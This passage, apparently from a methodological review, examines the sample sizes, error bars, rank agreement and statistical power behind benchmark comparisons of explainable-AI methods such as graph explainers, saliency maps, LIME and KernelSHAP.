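GraphFramEx has a similar problem. In most of its real graphs, the test set is 20% of the nodes. Two graphs of university web pages have only 183 nodes each, which leaves about 37 test nodes rather than 100. The error bars come from five seeds, so they show run noise, and also model noise if each seed trains a new network. Amara and colleagues say the bars show the variance. If so, a standard deviation of 0.05 would appear as a bar of 0.0025, and a reader who expects a standard deviation would greatly underestimate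 the spread.

In B-XAIC, the ± is probably the spread of the seven task averages. Each network learns to detect a pattern, such as a boron atom. If a molecule lacks the pattern, no atom should stand out, so the explanation scores 1 if its importance values contain no outliers and 0 if they do. The explainer Saliency averages 0.52 on these molecules, with a standard deviation of 0.13. This can't be the spread over molecules, because ones and zeros that average 0.52 have a standard deviation of 0.50.

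For molecules that contain the pattern, the score is higher the more consistently the explainer ranks the pattern's atoms above the others. Saliency averages 0.82 on these molecules. In an appendix, Proszewska and colleagues combine the two scores, 0.52 and 0.82, into 0.67 ± 0.15 and call the 0.15 a standard error, but it is half the difference between the scores. For another combination of network and explainer, the scores are 0.55 and 0.53, and the ± value shrinks to 0.01. They include the ± value to show the trade-off between the two scores, and it does not reflect how many molecules they tested.

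Nerini and colleagues do not define their ±, but one of their results strongly suggests that it measures the spread between datasets. Their "effective compactness" is the number of features or edges that the evaluator must change, most important first, before the prediction changes, up to a maximum of 100. For an explainer called GraphMask, the feature score on one group of tasks is 51.3 ± 68.8. Three or more numbers between 0 and 100 cannot have a standard deviation above 58, so the 68.8 must come from just two numbers, presumably the averages for the two datasets in that group, which would be about 3 and 100. GraphMask's result therefore depends heavily on the dataset, and the ± does not measure the noise from having only 100 instances.

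For this benchmark, Nerini and colleagues generated about two million explanations of only 1,000 distinct instances (nodes and edges), 100 in each of ten tasks. Many of the explanations are reruns, which reduce run noise but not instance noise. For each instance, the software repeats its measurements until the average is precise enough or clearly different from 0.5, or until it reaches 100 trials.

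### Why graph explainers are especially exposed

Few graphs come with a known explanation, so studies often reuse the same small datasets. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, noted that the papers presenting four explainers all used the same two artificial datasets. One of them, BA-Shapes, is a single graph with a base of 300 nodes, 80 attached "houses" of five nodes each, and some random edges. The network has to classify each node as the top, shoulder or bottom of a house, or as outside any house. The correct explanation for a node in a house is that house.

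Himmelhuber and colleagues published standard deviations for one explainer, GNNExplainer, and we can use these to estimate what such a graph can show. For the top nodes, the average score was 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Suppose a second explainer has the same standard deviation, and its scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the first. Detecting a difference of 0.03 would then take about 250 top nodes, but the graph has only 80. Even with all 80, and even if they were independent, the minimum detectable difference would be about 0.053. (One of the published standard deviations must be a misprint. It is 0.91 for scores that average 0.98, but scores between 0 and 1 with that average cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.14.)

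The nodes are not independent either. A three-layer network bases each prediction on nodes up to three steps away, so two nodes in the same house share much of their input, and they also have the same correct explanation. Scoring all five nodes of every house gives 400 scores, but if the m scores from each house have pairwise correlation r, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent scores. With m = 5 and r = 0.5, the factor is 3, so the average is only about as precise as one from 133 independent scores. Nodes in nearby houses may also share input, and all the scores depend on one graph and on the network trained on it.

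Researchers using artificial data can make more graphs. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) introduced ShapeGGen, a generator that produces many kinds of graphs along with their explanations. Generating several graphs and training a network on each would reduce the dependence between nodes and the model noise.

Testing on more graphs doesn't make scores reliable if the ground-truth explanations are wrong. Himmelhuber and colleagues found that the neural network often needed only part of the house motif, such as the triangle or the square, to classify a shoulder node correctly. An explainer that correctly reported the triangle would score lower for omitting the other nodes. Amara and colleagues found that personalised PageRank, which ranks edges by the structure of the graph without using the neural network, did best on artificial datasets of this type, while gradient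 methods did better on real graphs with complex structure.

Filters can make a small test set even smaller. Some evaluators explain only correctly classified instances, because a known explanation is a poor reference for judging explanations of wrong predictions. If a network classifies 60% of 37 test nodes correctly, 22 remain. Two networks also make different mistakes, so this filter leaves them with different sets of nodes, and comparing them loses some of the benefit of pairing. Other filters act on the data before training. The MUTAG dataset, which labels molecules by whether they cause mutations, has 4,337 molecules, but the benchmark that introduced ShapeGGen keeps only the 1,768 whose labels match the presence or absence of certain chemical groups. Using 20% of these for testing leaves about 350.

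B-XAIC avoids several of these problems. Its 50,000 molecules come from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds. Each molecule is a separate graph, so no two test instances share nodes, although related compounds may still be similar. The correct explanation follows from the task, because a molecule counts as containing boron only if it has a boron atom. Proszewska and colleagues acknowledge that a network might still rely on something else, and base their main comparison on the network design that predicts best.

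Even in this dataset, some scores come from few instances. The test set has about 5,000 molecules, a tenth of the total. Only 2.18% of the dataset contains boron, so only about 109 test molecules can be used to check whether an explainer finds the boron atom. In the task of detecting large rings, only 1.35% of molecules have no relevant part, or about 68 in the test set. If half the molecules pass the outlier test, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate is about ±0.12 for these 68 and ±0.014 for the roughly 4,900 test molecules without boron. The overall score averages the tasks, so it mixes very precise results with rough ones.

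### What surveys of the field have counted

Surveys cover many more papers, but they mainly count types of evaluation and numbers of human participants, rather than test instances. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) covers 606 papers from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 312 introduced an explainer. One in five of the 312 tested the explainer with users, and one in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that looked convincing and that the researchers may have picked for that reason. Hand-picked examples are not a random sample, so no standard error can be calculated for them.

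A later survey found that a much lower share of papers test explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of research papers. They searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment", which left 253 papers to read. Of these, 128 had tested explanations with people, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

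The 0.7% is better read as a lower limit, because Suh and colleagues checked only the 253 papers by hand and counted all the others as having no human test. Their search terms did not include "user study", so they would have missed a paper that used only that phrase in its abstract. The 18,254 papers also include some that did not set out to introduce an explainer, whereas Nauta and colleagues found their one in five only among papers that did. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their search had missed nine out of ten human tests, the true share would be only 7%.

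Of the 128 papers with human tests, 13 did not give the number of participants and 3 gave only an approximate number. Some had two or three domain experts.

In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2023) reviewed 220 user-study papers published between 2012 and July 2022. They found that 194 (88%) gave no reason for the number of participants, though even a rule of thumb, a limited budget or the size of earlier studies counted as a reason. Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 reported no power analysis. The review excluded studies with five or fewer participants.

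An appendix repeats the analysis for the 206 peer-reviewed papers. It reports 170 papers without a justification in one place, but the group sizes elsewhere imply 181. Only 181 is consistent with the main result of 194, because removing 14 papers from the review cannot reduce that count below 180.

Peters and Carman also recorded how far each paper generalised. They called a conclusion unrestricted if it referred to "people" or "users" in general, or otherwise suggested that the result held everywhere. They counted any paper with at least one such conclusion, even if it was more careful elsewhere. Of the 220 papers, 150 met this standard, and 127 of those gave no reason for their sample size. Of the 152 studies meant for lay users, 107 showed no sign of having asked participants about their technical background, which can affect how people respond to explanations.

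The evidence that broad claims are unrelated to sample size is weaker. Among the quantitative papers, the correlation between the two was 0.17 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.34), and Peters and Carman concluded that there was no evidence of a link. In the peer-reviewed subset, it was 0.21 (0.02 to 0.38). Only the second correlation is statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size, and both are consistent with a weak link between larger samples and broader claims.

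These surveys document how researchers test explainers and what they report, but they cannot show that any particular ranking is wrong. A sample of 60 participants may be large enough even if the researchers gave no reason for choosing that number, and a sample size based on a careful power analysis may be too small if they assumed too large an effect.

### Participants and explained items are both samples

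A user study samples both people and items to explain. If 200 people judge explanations of the same 10 images, the study may show a lot about how people react to those images but little about other images. Peters and Carman examined the number of participants, so a study could meet their standard and still have very few items.

Suppose each of P participants rates explainers A and B on each of I images, and we average the differences between the ratings. Then

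Var(average difference) = σ²_people / P + σ²_items / I + σ²_rest / (PI)

where σ²_people is the variance between people in how much they prefer A, σ²_items is the variance between images in how much people prefer A, and σ²_rest is everything else. The table uses made-up standard deviations of 0.2 for people, 0.2 for items and 0.4 for the rest.

| Participants | Images | Ratings of each explainer | Standard error |
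|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.065 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 0.063 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 0.043 |

With 10 images, having ten times as many participants hardly reduces the standard error. Using 40 participants and 50 images lowers it by a third for the same number of ratings. Treating the 2,000 differences as independent would give a standard error of about 0.011, which is far too small for any of these designs.

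### When a small test set is enough

A small test set can be enough to detect a large difference between explainers. On the HELOC data, LIME has a feature agreement of 0.910 and SHAP 0.195. With 1,000 instances and standard errors below 0.005, the standard deviations must be below 0.16. Ten loan applicants would therefore have been plenty to show that LIME has higher feature agreement than SHAP on this model.

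A benchmark can be large enough for one comparison and too small for another. Nerini and colleagues measure "pertinence", how often removing elements in the explainer's order lowers the output more than removing them in a random order. For node classification, Input × Gradient (another name for Gradient × Input) has a feature pertinence of 0.94, while GraphMask has 0.52. A hundred nodes per dataset are ample to detect a gap of that size on a given dataset and network. For edges, Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, has a pertinence of 0.87, and Input × Gradient has 0.86. With the variances from our earlier example, detecting a difference of 0.01 would take about 3,900 instances.

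Nerini and colleagues recommend at least 50 to 100 instances for a first assessment and 200 or more before using an explainer in production. In our example, a comparison on 200 instances would usually detect only differences of about 0.044 or more, which is enough to rule out a poor explainer but usually not to rank the best ones.

Computing time is another reason for small test sets. In the same benchmark, GraphMask took an average of 12.4 seconds to explain one edge-classification prediction, while Saliency took 0.02 seconds. Measuring stability requires at least 30 pairs of explanations per instance, so 100 edges would take about 21 hours with GraphMask and two minutes with Saliency, for each dataset and network.

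However, reruns take up most of GraphMask's 21 hours. Explaining 440 different edges once each would take about an hour and a half. Researchers could therefore measure stability on a small subset and use the time saved to score more instances. For gradient methods that need only one pass through the network, computing time is hardly a reason to stop at 100 instances.

Human participants are expensive too, and Peters and Carman accept that a pilot study can be small. But only 11 of the 220 papers they reviewed described the work as preliminary, pilot or exploratory. Peters and Carman also warn that very large samples can make a trivial difference statistically significant.

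A researcher may not need to know which of two nearly equal explainers is better. Nerini and colleagues recommend Input × Gradient over Integrated Gradients for most graph tasks because it gives similar scores and is much faster. This advice depends only on the gap in scores being small, not on which explainer is ahead by 0.01. A confidence interval for the paired difference would show how large the gap could be.

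## How much saliency scores differ from image to image

Most benchmarks publish only average scores, so readers can't check whether the explainer with the best average also does best on most images. A few studies of saliency maps have kept the scores for each image and compared the rankings. They find that the order of the explainers changes a great deal from one image to the next, even when there are enough images that the overall order by average score is in little doubt.

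### Treating images as raters

Suppose we score three explainers on three photographs and rank them on each one, with 1 for the best.

| Photograph | Explainer A | Explainer B | Explainer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Frog | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Truck | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average rank | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.67 |

The average ranks put A first, B second and C third, but only the dog photograph gives that order. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the three rankings agree. Researchers normally use it to check whether several people give the same items similar ratings. Here the images are the raters and the explainers are the items. The formula is

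α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o measures how much the rankings differ between images, and D_e how much they would differ if the ranks were shuffled at random. For rankings without ties, we can measure the disagreement between two ranks by their squared difference. Explainer A's ranks are 1, 1 and 2, so comparing the photographs two at a time gives 0, 1 and 1. B's ranks give 1, 1 and 4, and C's give 1, 0 and 1. D_o is the average of these nine numbers, 10/9, or 1.11. To find D_e, we ignore which explainer each rank belongs to and average the squared difference over all 36 pairs of the nine ranks, which gives 1.5. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1.11/1.5 = 0.26.

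Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. A negative value means the rankings differ more than they would by chance. If the truck image had given the same ranking as the dog image, alpha would have been 0.70.

With many images, alpha is almost equal to the average correlation between two images' rankings of the explainers. Its value depends on the explainers, the metric and the kind of image, so testing more images makes the estimate of alpha more precise but does not raise alpha itself.

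### Ten thousand images and little agreement

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and made saliency maps for all 10,000 test images. They compared four explainers: sensitivity analysis (the size of the gradient), Gradient × Input, deep Taylor decomposition (which traces the output back through the network's layers) and DeepSHAP (a fast version of SHAP for neural networks). They also included an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the network.

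Tomsett and colleagues scored each map with three metrics. "Most relevant first" is a form of deletion. It replaces up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, starting with the most important, and averages the drop in the network's confidence, so a larger drop is better. "Least relevant first" starts with the least important pixels, so a smaller drop is better. The faithfulness correlation changes one pixel at a time and correlates each pixel's importance with the change in the output. They ran every metric twice, first replacing pixels with the dataset's average colour and then with random colours.

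With 10,000 images, the 95% confidence intervals for the average drops in confidence were so narrow that they barely showed on the plots. But scores varied widely from image to image, and the rankings agreed poorly. The table gives alpha for each metric, with 100 pixels replaced for the two deletion metrics.

| Metric | Average colour | Random colours | Average colour, without edge detector | Random colours, without edge detector |
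|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest value, 0.48, has a 99.9% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.50. Researchers often call raters unreliable if alpha is below 0.65, and every combination is below that threshold. Replacing fewer pixels usually made agreement worse. With 20 pixels instead of 100, the value of 0.48 fell to 0.29.

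Alpha also depends on which explainers are compared. If four explainers rank in random order on each image and a fifth always comes last, alpha would be about 0.5, even though the metric could not separate the better four. The edge detector, which ranked consistently low on "most relevant first", had a milder effect of this kind. Leaving it out reduced alpha from 0.48 to 0.37.

The 0.65 threshold may also be too strict for images, because one explainer may really be better on frogs and another on trucks, whereas two people who rate the same essay are supposed to agree. Tomsett and colleagues found that all their metrics depended on the class of the image. Maps of frogs, for example, generally scored better than other maps on "most relevant first" and worse on "least relevant first". A random set of 50 test images could easily contain two frogs or eight. Pairing removes the part of the class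 effect that all explainers share, but not the part that favours one of them.

Scores also varied with the network's confidence, which was above 99% on 59% of the test images. On "least relevant first", the two explainers that give some pixels negative importance did worse than a random order of pixels over the whole test set, but better than random on the 1,600 images where the network was at most 80% confident. Whether these explainers beat a random order therefore depends on how many high-confidence images the test set contains.

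Tomsett and colleagues also measured how strongly the explainers' scores rise and fall together across images, which determines how much pairing helps. Without the edge detector, the average rank correlation between explainers was 0.47 to 0.67 for "most relevant first", depending on the settings. The correlation of 0.6 in the earlier made-up example was therefore realistic for this metric. By the earlier formula, pairing would be worth two to three times as many images. For the faithfulness correlation, the figures were only 0.13 to 0.18, so pairing would be worth about 15% to 22% more images. (The formula strictly requires ordinary correlations, so these are rough conversions.)

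These results come from one network and one dataset. Tomsett and colleagues present them as an illustration that such metrics can be unreliable, and recommend that others repeat the checks on their own models and data.

### Why the average can be certain when the next image is not

Tomsett and colleagues conclude that average scores don't reliably predict how explainers will compare on future images. This is right for a single image, but the average over many images is much easier to predict.

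In the earlier example, explainer A's average score was 0.03 higher than B's, and the paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.224. If the differences are normally distributed, A scores higher than B on about 55% of photographs. With 10,000 photographs, the average difference would be about 13 standard errors from zero, so we could be practically certain that A is better on average. But A would still score lower on about 45% of photographs, so knowing this would barely help us predict which explainer will score higher on the next one.

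The Spearman–Brown formula, which comes from educational testing, extends this to a whole ranking. If two single images have rankings that correlate at α, then the average ranks from two separate sets of n images should correlate at about

nα / (1 + (n − 1)α)

The next table applies it to four of the alphas that Tomsett and colleagues found.

| Alpha | 1 image | 10 images | 50 images | 256 images | 10,000 images |
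|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ten images give fairly stable average ranks when alpha is 0.48, but 50 images are not enough when alpha is 0.04. However, a correlation describes the ranking as a whole, so even a correlation of 0.98 can leave the order of two nearly equal explainers in doubt if the others are far apart.

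Whether a low alpha matters therefore depends on the decision. A company that wants one explainer for all its users can rely on the average if the test set is large enough. A radiologist looking at the map of one scan can't assume that the explainer with the best average gave the best map for that scan.

### Agreement on eight datasets

In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with 14 explainers and eight datasets. Two datasets have small greyscale pictures (MNIST's handwritten digits and FashionMNIST's clothes), three have small colour pictures, and three, including ImageNet, have larger photographs. Gevaert and colleagues scored the explainers on 256 images from each dataset, all of which the network had classified correctly.

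Most metrics again had low alphas. The rankings agreed best on the two greyscale datasets, but they were not clearly more consistent on small colour pictures than on large photographs. No metric meant to measure a map's correctness was the most consistent on every dataset, and Insertion was among the least consistent on nearly all of them.

Part of the disagreement between images is noise in the metric. Sensitivity-n, one of the metrics, removes 100 random sets of n pixels from an image. The score is the correlation, across these sets, between the total importance of the removed pixels and the change in the output. A large photograph has so many possible sets of pixels that 100 are a poor sample. To reduce this noise, Gevaert and colleagues proposed removing whole segments of the image instead of single pixels, because an image has far fewer segments than pixels.

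The pixel and segment versions were each computed 100 times on each of 256 images. On large photographs, noise from the random sets made up a much smaller share of the variance with segments than with pixels, and alpha was also higher with segments. Some of the apparent disagreement about which explainer is best therefore came from the random choice of which pixels to remove.

Gevaert and colleagues suggest choosing metrics with a pilot study. In their example, they scored 64 ImageNet images and dropped every metric with an alpha below 0.3. The remaining metrics need fewer images to establish a ranking because they are more consistent, but a metric can be consistent for the wrong reason.

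The metric with the highest alphas in the 2022 study was Impact Coverage. It pastes a patch designed to change the network's answer onto the photograph, and measures how well the explainer's most important pixels cover the patch. If only a few pixels in the patch matter, an explainer that marks just those pixels scores lower than one that marks the whole patch. In a revised version of the study published under the same title, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) suggest that this may favour explainers with coarse maps. Such a bias would raise alpha, because it would favour the same explainers on every image.

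### Counting the images that each explainer wins

The share of images on which one explainer beats another is easier to interpret than a difference of 0.03 on an arbitrary scale. Gevaert and colleagues called this share the "common language effect size" in 2022 and the "probability of superiority" in 2024. They used it to compare DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT explains an output by comparing each neuron's activity with its activity on one reference image. DeepSHAP averages this over several reference images, which takes much more computing time.

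DeepSHAP's extra computation seemed worthwhile on ImageNet, where DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of images by most metrics. The two explainers were much closer on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST DeepLIFT won on most images by almost every metric. Each dataset had its own network, so the reversal could come from the networks as well as from the images. Either way, a benchmark on MNIST would have been a poor guide to choosing between the two on ImageNet.

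The simplest way to test such a share is a sign test, which counts wins and checks whether the count is too far from half to be due to chance. The table shows how many images the sign test needs for 80% power at the 5% level. For comparison, the last column gives the number for a paired t-test, which also uses the size of each difference and assumes that the differences are normally distributed.

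| True share of images won by A | Images needed, sign test | Images needed, paired t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 3,100 |
| 55% | 780 | 500 |
| 60% | 190 | 120 |
| 70% | 47 | 30 |
| 80% | 20 | 13 |

A test set of 50 images is enough if explainer A wins on 70% of images, but far too small if A wins on 55%.

In 2022, Gevaert and colleagues compared explainers with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size, ignoring their signs, and then compares the total ranks of A's wins and B's wins. The test is almost as efficient as the t-test when the differences follow a bell curve. They plotted the share of images on which one explainer beat the other only if the result was significant at the 1% level. With 256 images, the test would detect a true share of 55% only about 27% of the time, and it reaches 80% power at a share of about 59%. A missing bar is therefore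 weak evidence that two explainers are equal. The bars that do appear tend to exaggerate the winner's advantage because only significant results were plotted, an effect known as the winner's curse, but this can't explain a share near 80%.

An explainer can beat another on most images and still have a lower average benchmark score. Suppose explainer A beats explainer B by 0.02 on 60% of images and loses by 0.05 on the other 40%. A's average is then 0.008 lower. Reporting both the share of images won and the average would show that A is usually better but loses by a larger margin when it is worse.

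The 2024 version replaced the signed-rank tests with paired t-tests, which test the average difference, the quantity that determines a benchmark ranking. For comparisons with a baseline, it added a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. It also reported Cohen's d, the average paired difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Cohen's d is useful for planning because a comparison needs about (2.8/d)² images. But Gevaert and colleagues rescaled the values so that the best explainer has a d of 1 on each metric, and the original values can't be recovered from the rescaled ones.

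Another added check replaces the network's learned weights with random ones. The saliency map should then change, because it is supposed to explain what the network has learned. The explainer XRAI passed this check on MNIST, the only dataset on which its developers had run it, but failed on other datasets. This is a further reason not to assume that a result on one dataset holds on another.

### Significant differences that hardly matter

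*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* compares 11 networks from three families to test whether larger networks produce better maps. It uses five explainers and three datasets: chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, chest X-rays with collapsed lungs, and photographs of pets. People had outlined the infected area, the collapsed lung or the animal in each image. One of the two scores, relevance rank accuracy, is the share of the map's K most important pixels that fall inside the outlined region, where K is the number of pixels in that region. The other score depends on whether positive importance lies inside the region and negative importance outside it.

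Relevance rank accuracy varies between images partly because the region covers more of some images than others, whatever the explainer. A map of random numbers scores, on average, the share of the image that the region covers. In the pet photographs, this share has a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. The study used the Mann–Whitney and Kruskal–Wallis tests, which treat the scores from different networks as independent samples and so do not remove this variation. If the scores for each network came from the same images, a paired test could have detected smaller differences.

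Of 90 tests for an effect of network size, 42 were significant after a correction for multiple testing. The largest network in the family came first in only 11 of these. Most of the effects were tiny. For comparisons of two networks, the study reports Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random image scored with one network gets a higher score than a random image scored with the other, minus the probability of the reverse. Unlike the share of images won, it does not compare the two networks on the same image. One comparison was significant with a delta of 0.08, which means that the better network has the higher score in 54% of such random draws.

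Even these results may overstate the evidence, because the 600 scores in each group come from only three networks, one trained with each seed. One of the clearest effects of network size was on the COVID-19 images with the explainer Grad-CAM. The largest DenseNet averaged 0.323 and the smallest 0.221, with standard deviations over the three seeds of 0.04 and 0.05. The test on 600 scores per group gave p < 0.01 for the DenseNet family. Comparing the three averages for the largest network with the three for the smallest gives a p-value of about 0.05.

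The power estimates come from resampling the study's own scores and add little to the p-values. The estimated power was 0.06 when the corrected p-value was 0.81, 0.28 when it was 0.42, and about 0.7 when it was 0.04.

The two numbers move together because resampling treats the observed difference as the true one. If a result lies exactly on the threshold for significance, about half of the resampled results will fall above it, so the estimated power will be about 50%. A result far below the threshold will always seem to have low power. (The power at a corrected p-value of 0.04 is above 50% because the resampled tests do not correct for multiple testing. The study says that this makes its estimates slightly optimistic.)

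A confidence interval is more informative than the estimated power. Cliff's delta was −0.01 in the comparison between two sizes of vision transformer, which had a p-value of 0.81. If the 600 images per network are independent, the 95% interval for delta runs from about −0.075 to 0.055. This rules out all but small differences for the networks tested, whereas the estimated power of 0.06 suggests that the study was too small to support any conclusion. Whatever the observed result, 600 images per group give about 85% power to detect a delta of 0.10.

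### When metrics disagree about the winner

More images can't settle a ranking if two metrics favour different explainers. In Tomsett and colleagues' study, Gradient × Input ranked highest on "most relevant first" when the average colour replaced the removed pixels, and lowest on "least relevant first". The edge detector did poorly on the first metric and best on the second. The study used 10,000 images, so sampling error can't explain such a reversal.

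Tomsett and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the way the metrics remove pixels. Edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition give low importance to large areas of uniform colour. Removing those areas first takes little information from the network, so these maps score well on "least relevant first". "Most relevant first" removes the pixels along an edge early, but replacing them all with the average colour leaves the edge visible with a different contrast. The network can still use the edge, so its confidence drops less than it should. Random colours destroy edges more thoroughly, and both explainers scored better when they were used. This part of the disagreement is a flaw in the measurement that a better way of removing pixels could reduce.

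Some images may also be fragile, meaning that the network's confidence falls whichever pixels are removed. For DeepSHAP, the drops in confidence under the two deletion orders had a rank correlation of 0.77 across images. A large drop is good on one metric and bad on the other, so DeepSHAP tended to score best on one metric for the same images where it scored worst on the other.

Gevaert and colleagues found low correlations between most pairs of metrics in a much larger selection. The way pixels were masked within one metric usually mattered less. On ImageNet, deletion scores with constant and blurred masks had a correlation of 0.87, although insertion scores with constant and random masks had a correlation of only 0.54. Also on ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored better than DeepSHAP on most metrics, but DeepSHAP scored clearly better on two others. One of these removes whole segments in order of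 importance, and the other counts how many pixels must be removed before the network changes its answer. Many of these differences were significant with 256 images, so a larger test set would mostly make the contradictory results more certain.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such contradictions would remain even if every metric worked perfectly. Two of the criteria they examine apply to explanations that pick out a few important words or features. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's output when only the selected features remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the selected features are removed, so higher is better.

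A made-up film review shows how the two can conflict. The model gives it a 0.90 probability of being positive. Without any of the words "excellent", "superb" and "recommended", the probability would be 0.50. Including "excellent", "superb" or both adds 0.30, and including "recommended" adds 0.10.

| Word selected | Output with only this word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Output without this word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
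|---|---|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| "recommended" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

"Excellent" scores higher on sufficiency because that word alone nearly preserves the output. "Recommended" scores higher on comprehensiveness because "superb" can make up for the loss of "excellent", but no other word can make up for the loss of "recommended". There is no noise in this example, and both results are correct. The two criteria would still rank the words differently if we averaged over ten thousand such reviews.

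Shanklin and colleagues prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can each reverse the ranking given by either of the others. Infidelity measures how far the output changes predicted by the importance values are from the actual changes. They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. Selecting a word could mean "this is enough for the prediction" or "the prediction depends on this", and someone has to decide which claim is meant before a metric can test it. The edge problem that Tomsett and colleagues found shows that measurement errors also cause some disagreements, and Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement value can be either a source of measurement error or part of the claim being tested.

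They suggest choosing the criterion according to what the explanation is for, and give the example of letters that explain why a lender refused credit. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent enquiries add 2.5. A Shapley-based procedure splits the joint effect into 2 points each, so a letter with room for two reasons would name missed payments and enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the applicant would have no reason from the letter to check it.

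## What changes when the explainer is rerun or the model retrained

Most studies of run noise (from rerunning the explainer) and model noise (from retraining the model) compare the explanations themselves, for example by checking whether the same feature ranks first in two runs. Few measure how much a benchmark score changes, and explanations can change a lot while the score changes little.

### Why LIME and KernelSHAP give a new answer each time

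LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, both change the input many times, record the model's outputs and fit a weighted regression to them. For the loan applicant in the first example, KernelSHAP keeps some of the four facts, fills in the rest from other people's records and averages the model's output over those records. It repeats this with other sets of kept facts, then fits

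output ≈ b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + b₃z₃ + b₄z₄

where z₁ is 1 for sets that include the first fact and 0 for the others. The coefficients b₁ to b₄ are the explanation.

KernelSHAP fits a weighted regression in which each set of s features out of d has the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)], where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, each set of one or three has a weight of 1/4 and each set of two has a weight of 1/8. The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, so the regression must match the model exactly on those two sets. If the regression uses every set, these weights make its coefficients equal to the Shapley values. With many features, there are too many sets to use them all, so the software uses a random sample.

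Each run of LIME or KernelSHAP draws a new sample of changed inputs and so fits a slightly different regression. LIME hides random regions of images and usually adds random noise to the values in tables, then weights each changed input by how close it is to the original. KernelSHAP has a second source of variation if each run also draws new background records.

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset. Each run used 1,000 perturbed inputs and reported the top five features. Only three features appeared in all 100 runs, and their order varied between runs.

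### How the spread shrinks with more samples

Covert and Lee (2020) prove in *Improving KernelSHAP* that the variance of attributions from a modified KernelSHAP falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of sampled sets. In their experiments, the variance of the ordinary version fell at the same rate. In 250 runs on one prediction from census data, nearly all the error was variance rather than bias.

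Covert and Lee suggest sampling until the largest standard deviation is below a chosen share, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. If the standard deviation is 4% of that gap after 1,000 samples, reaching 1% will take about 16,000. They also reduce the noise by pairing each sampled set of features with the set of all the other features. On four datasets, this cut the number of samples needed by a factor of 2.5 to 14.

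Ranking features reliably may take many more samples than estimating their attributions. Suppose a LIME run with n perturbed samples puts feature 1 ahead of feature 2 by Δ, and the standard error of this lead is s/√n. A second run is also noisy, so the difference between the two runs' leads has standard deviation s√(2/n). Zhou and colleagues use this to estimate the chance that a rerun would reverse the order. If Δ is half of s√(2/n) at n = 1,000, the chance is about 31%, and reducing it to 5% takes about 10,800 samples. If the two features are equally important, no number of samples is enough, so their method stops at a preset limit.

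The noise also depends on how many features the regression has to estimate. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) ran LIME repeatedly on scanned documents, using several ways of dividing the page into regions. When the regions were a grid of 16 rectangles, the importance rankings from two runs had an average correlation of 0.975. When they were the page's text boxes plus a grid over the rest of the page, the correlation was 0.843 with a 4 × 4 grid and 0.615 with a 30 × 10 grid. Quickshift, a standard method that groups similar pixels, gave 0.432. The text boxes alone gave 0.933, slightly below the 16 rectangles, but had better average scores for both insertion (0.764 against 0.589) and deletion (0.031 against 0.126).

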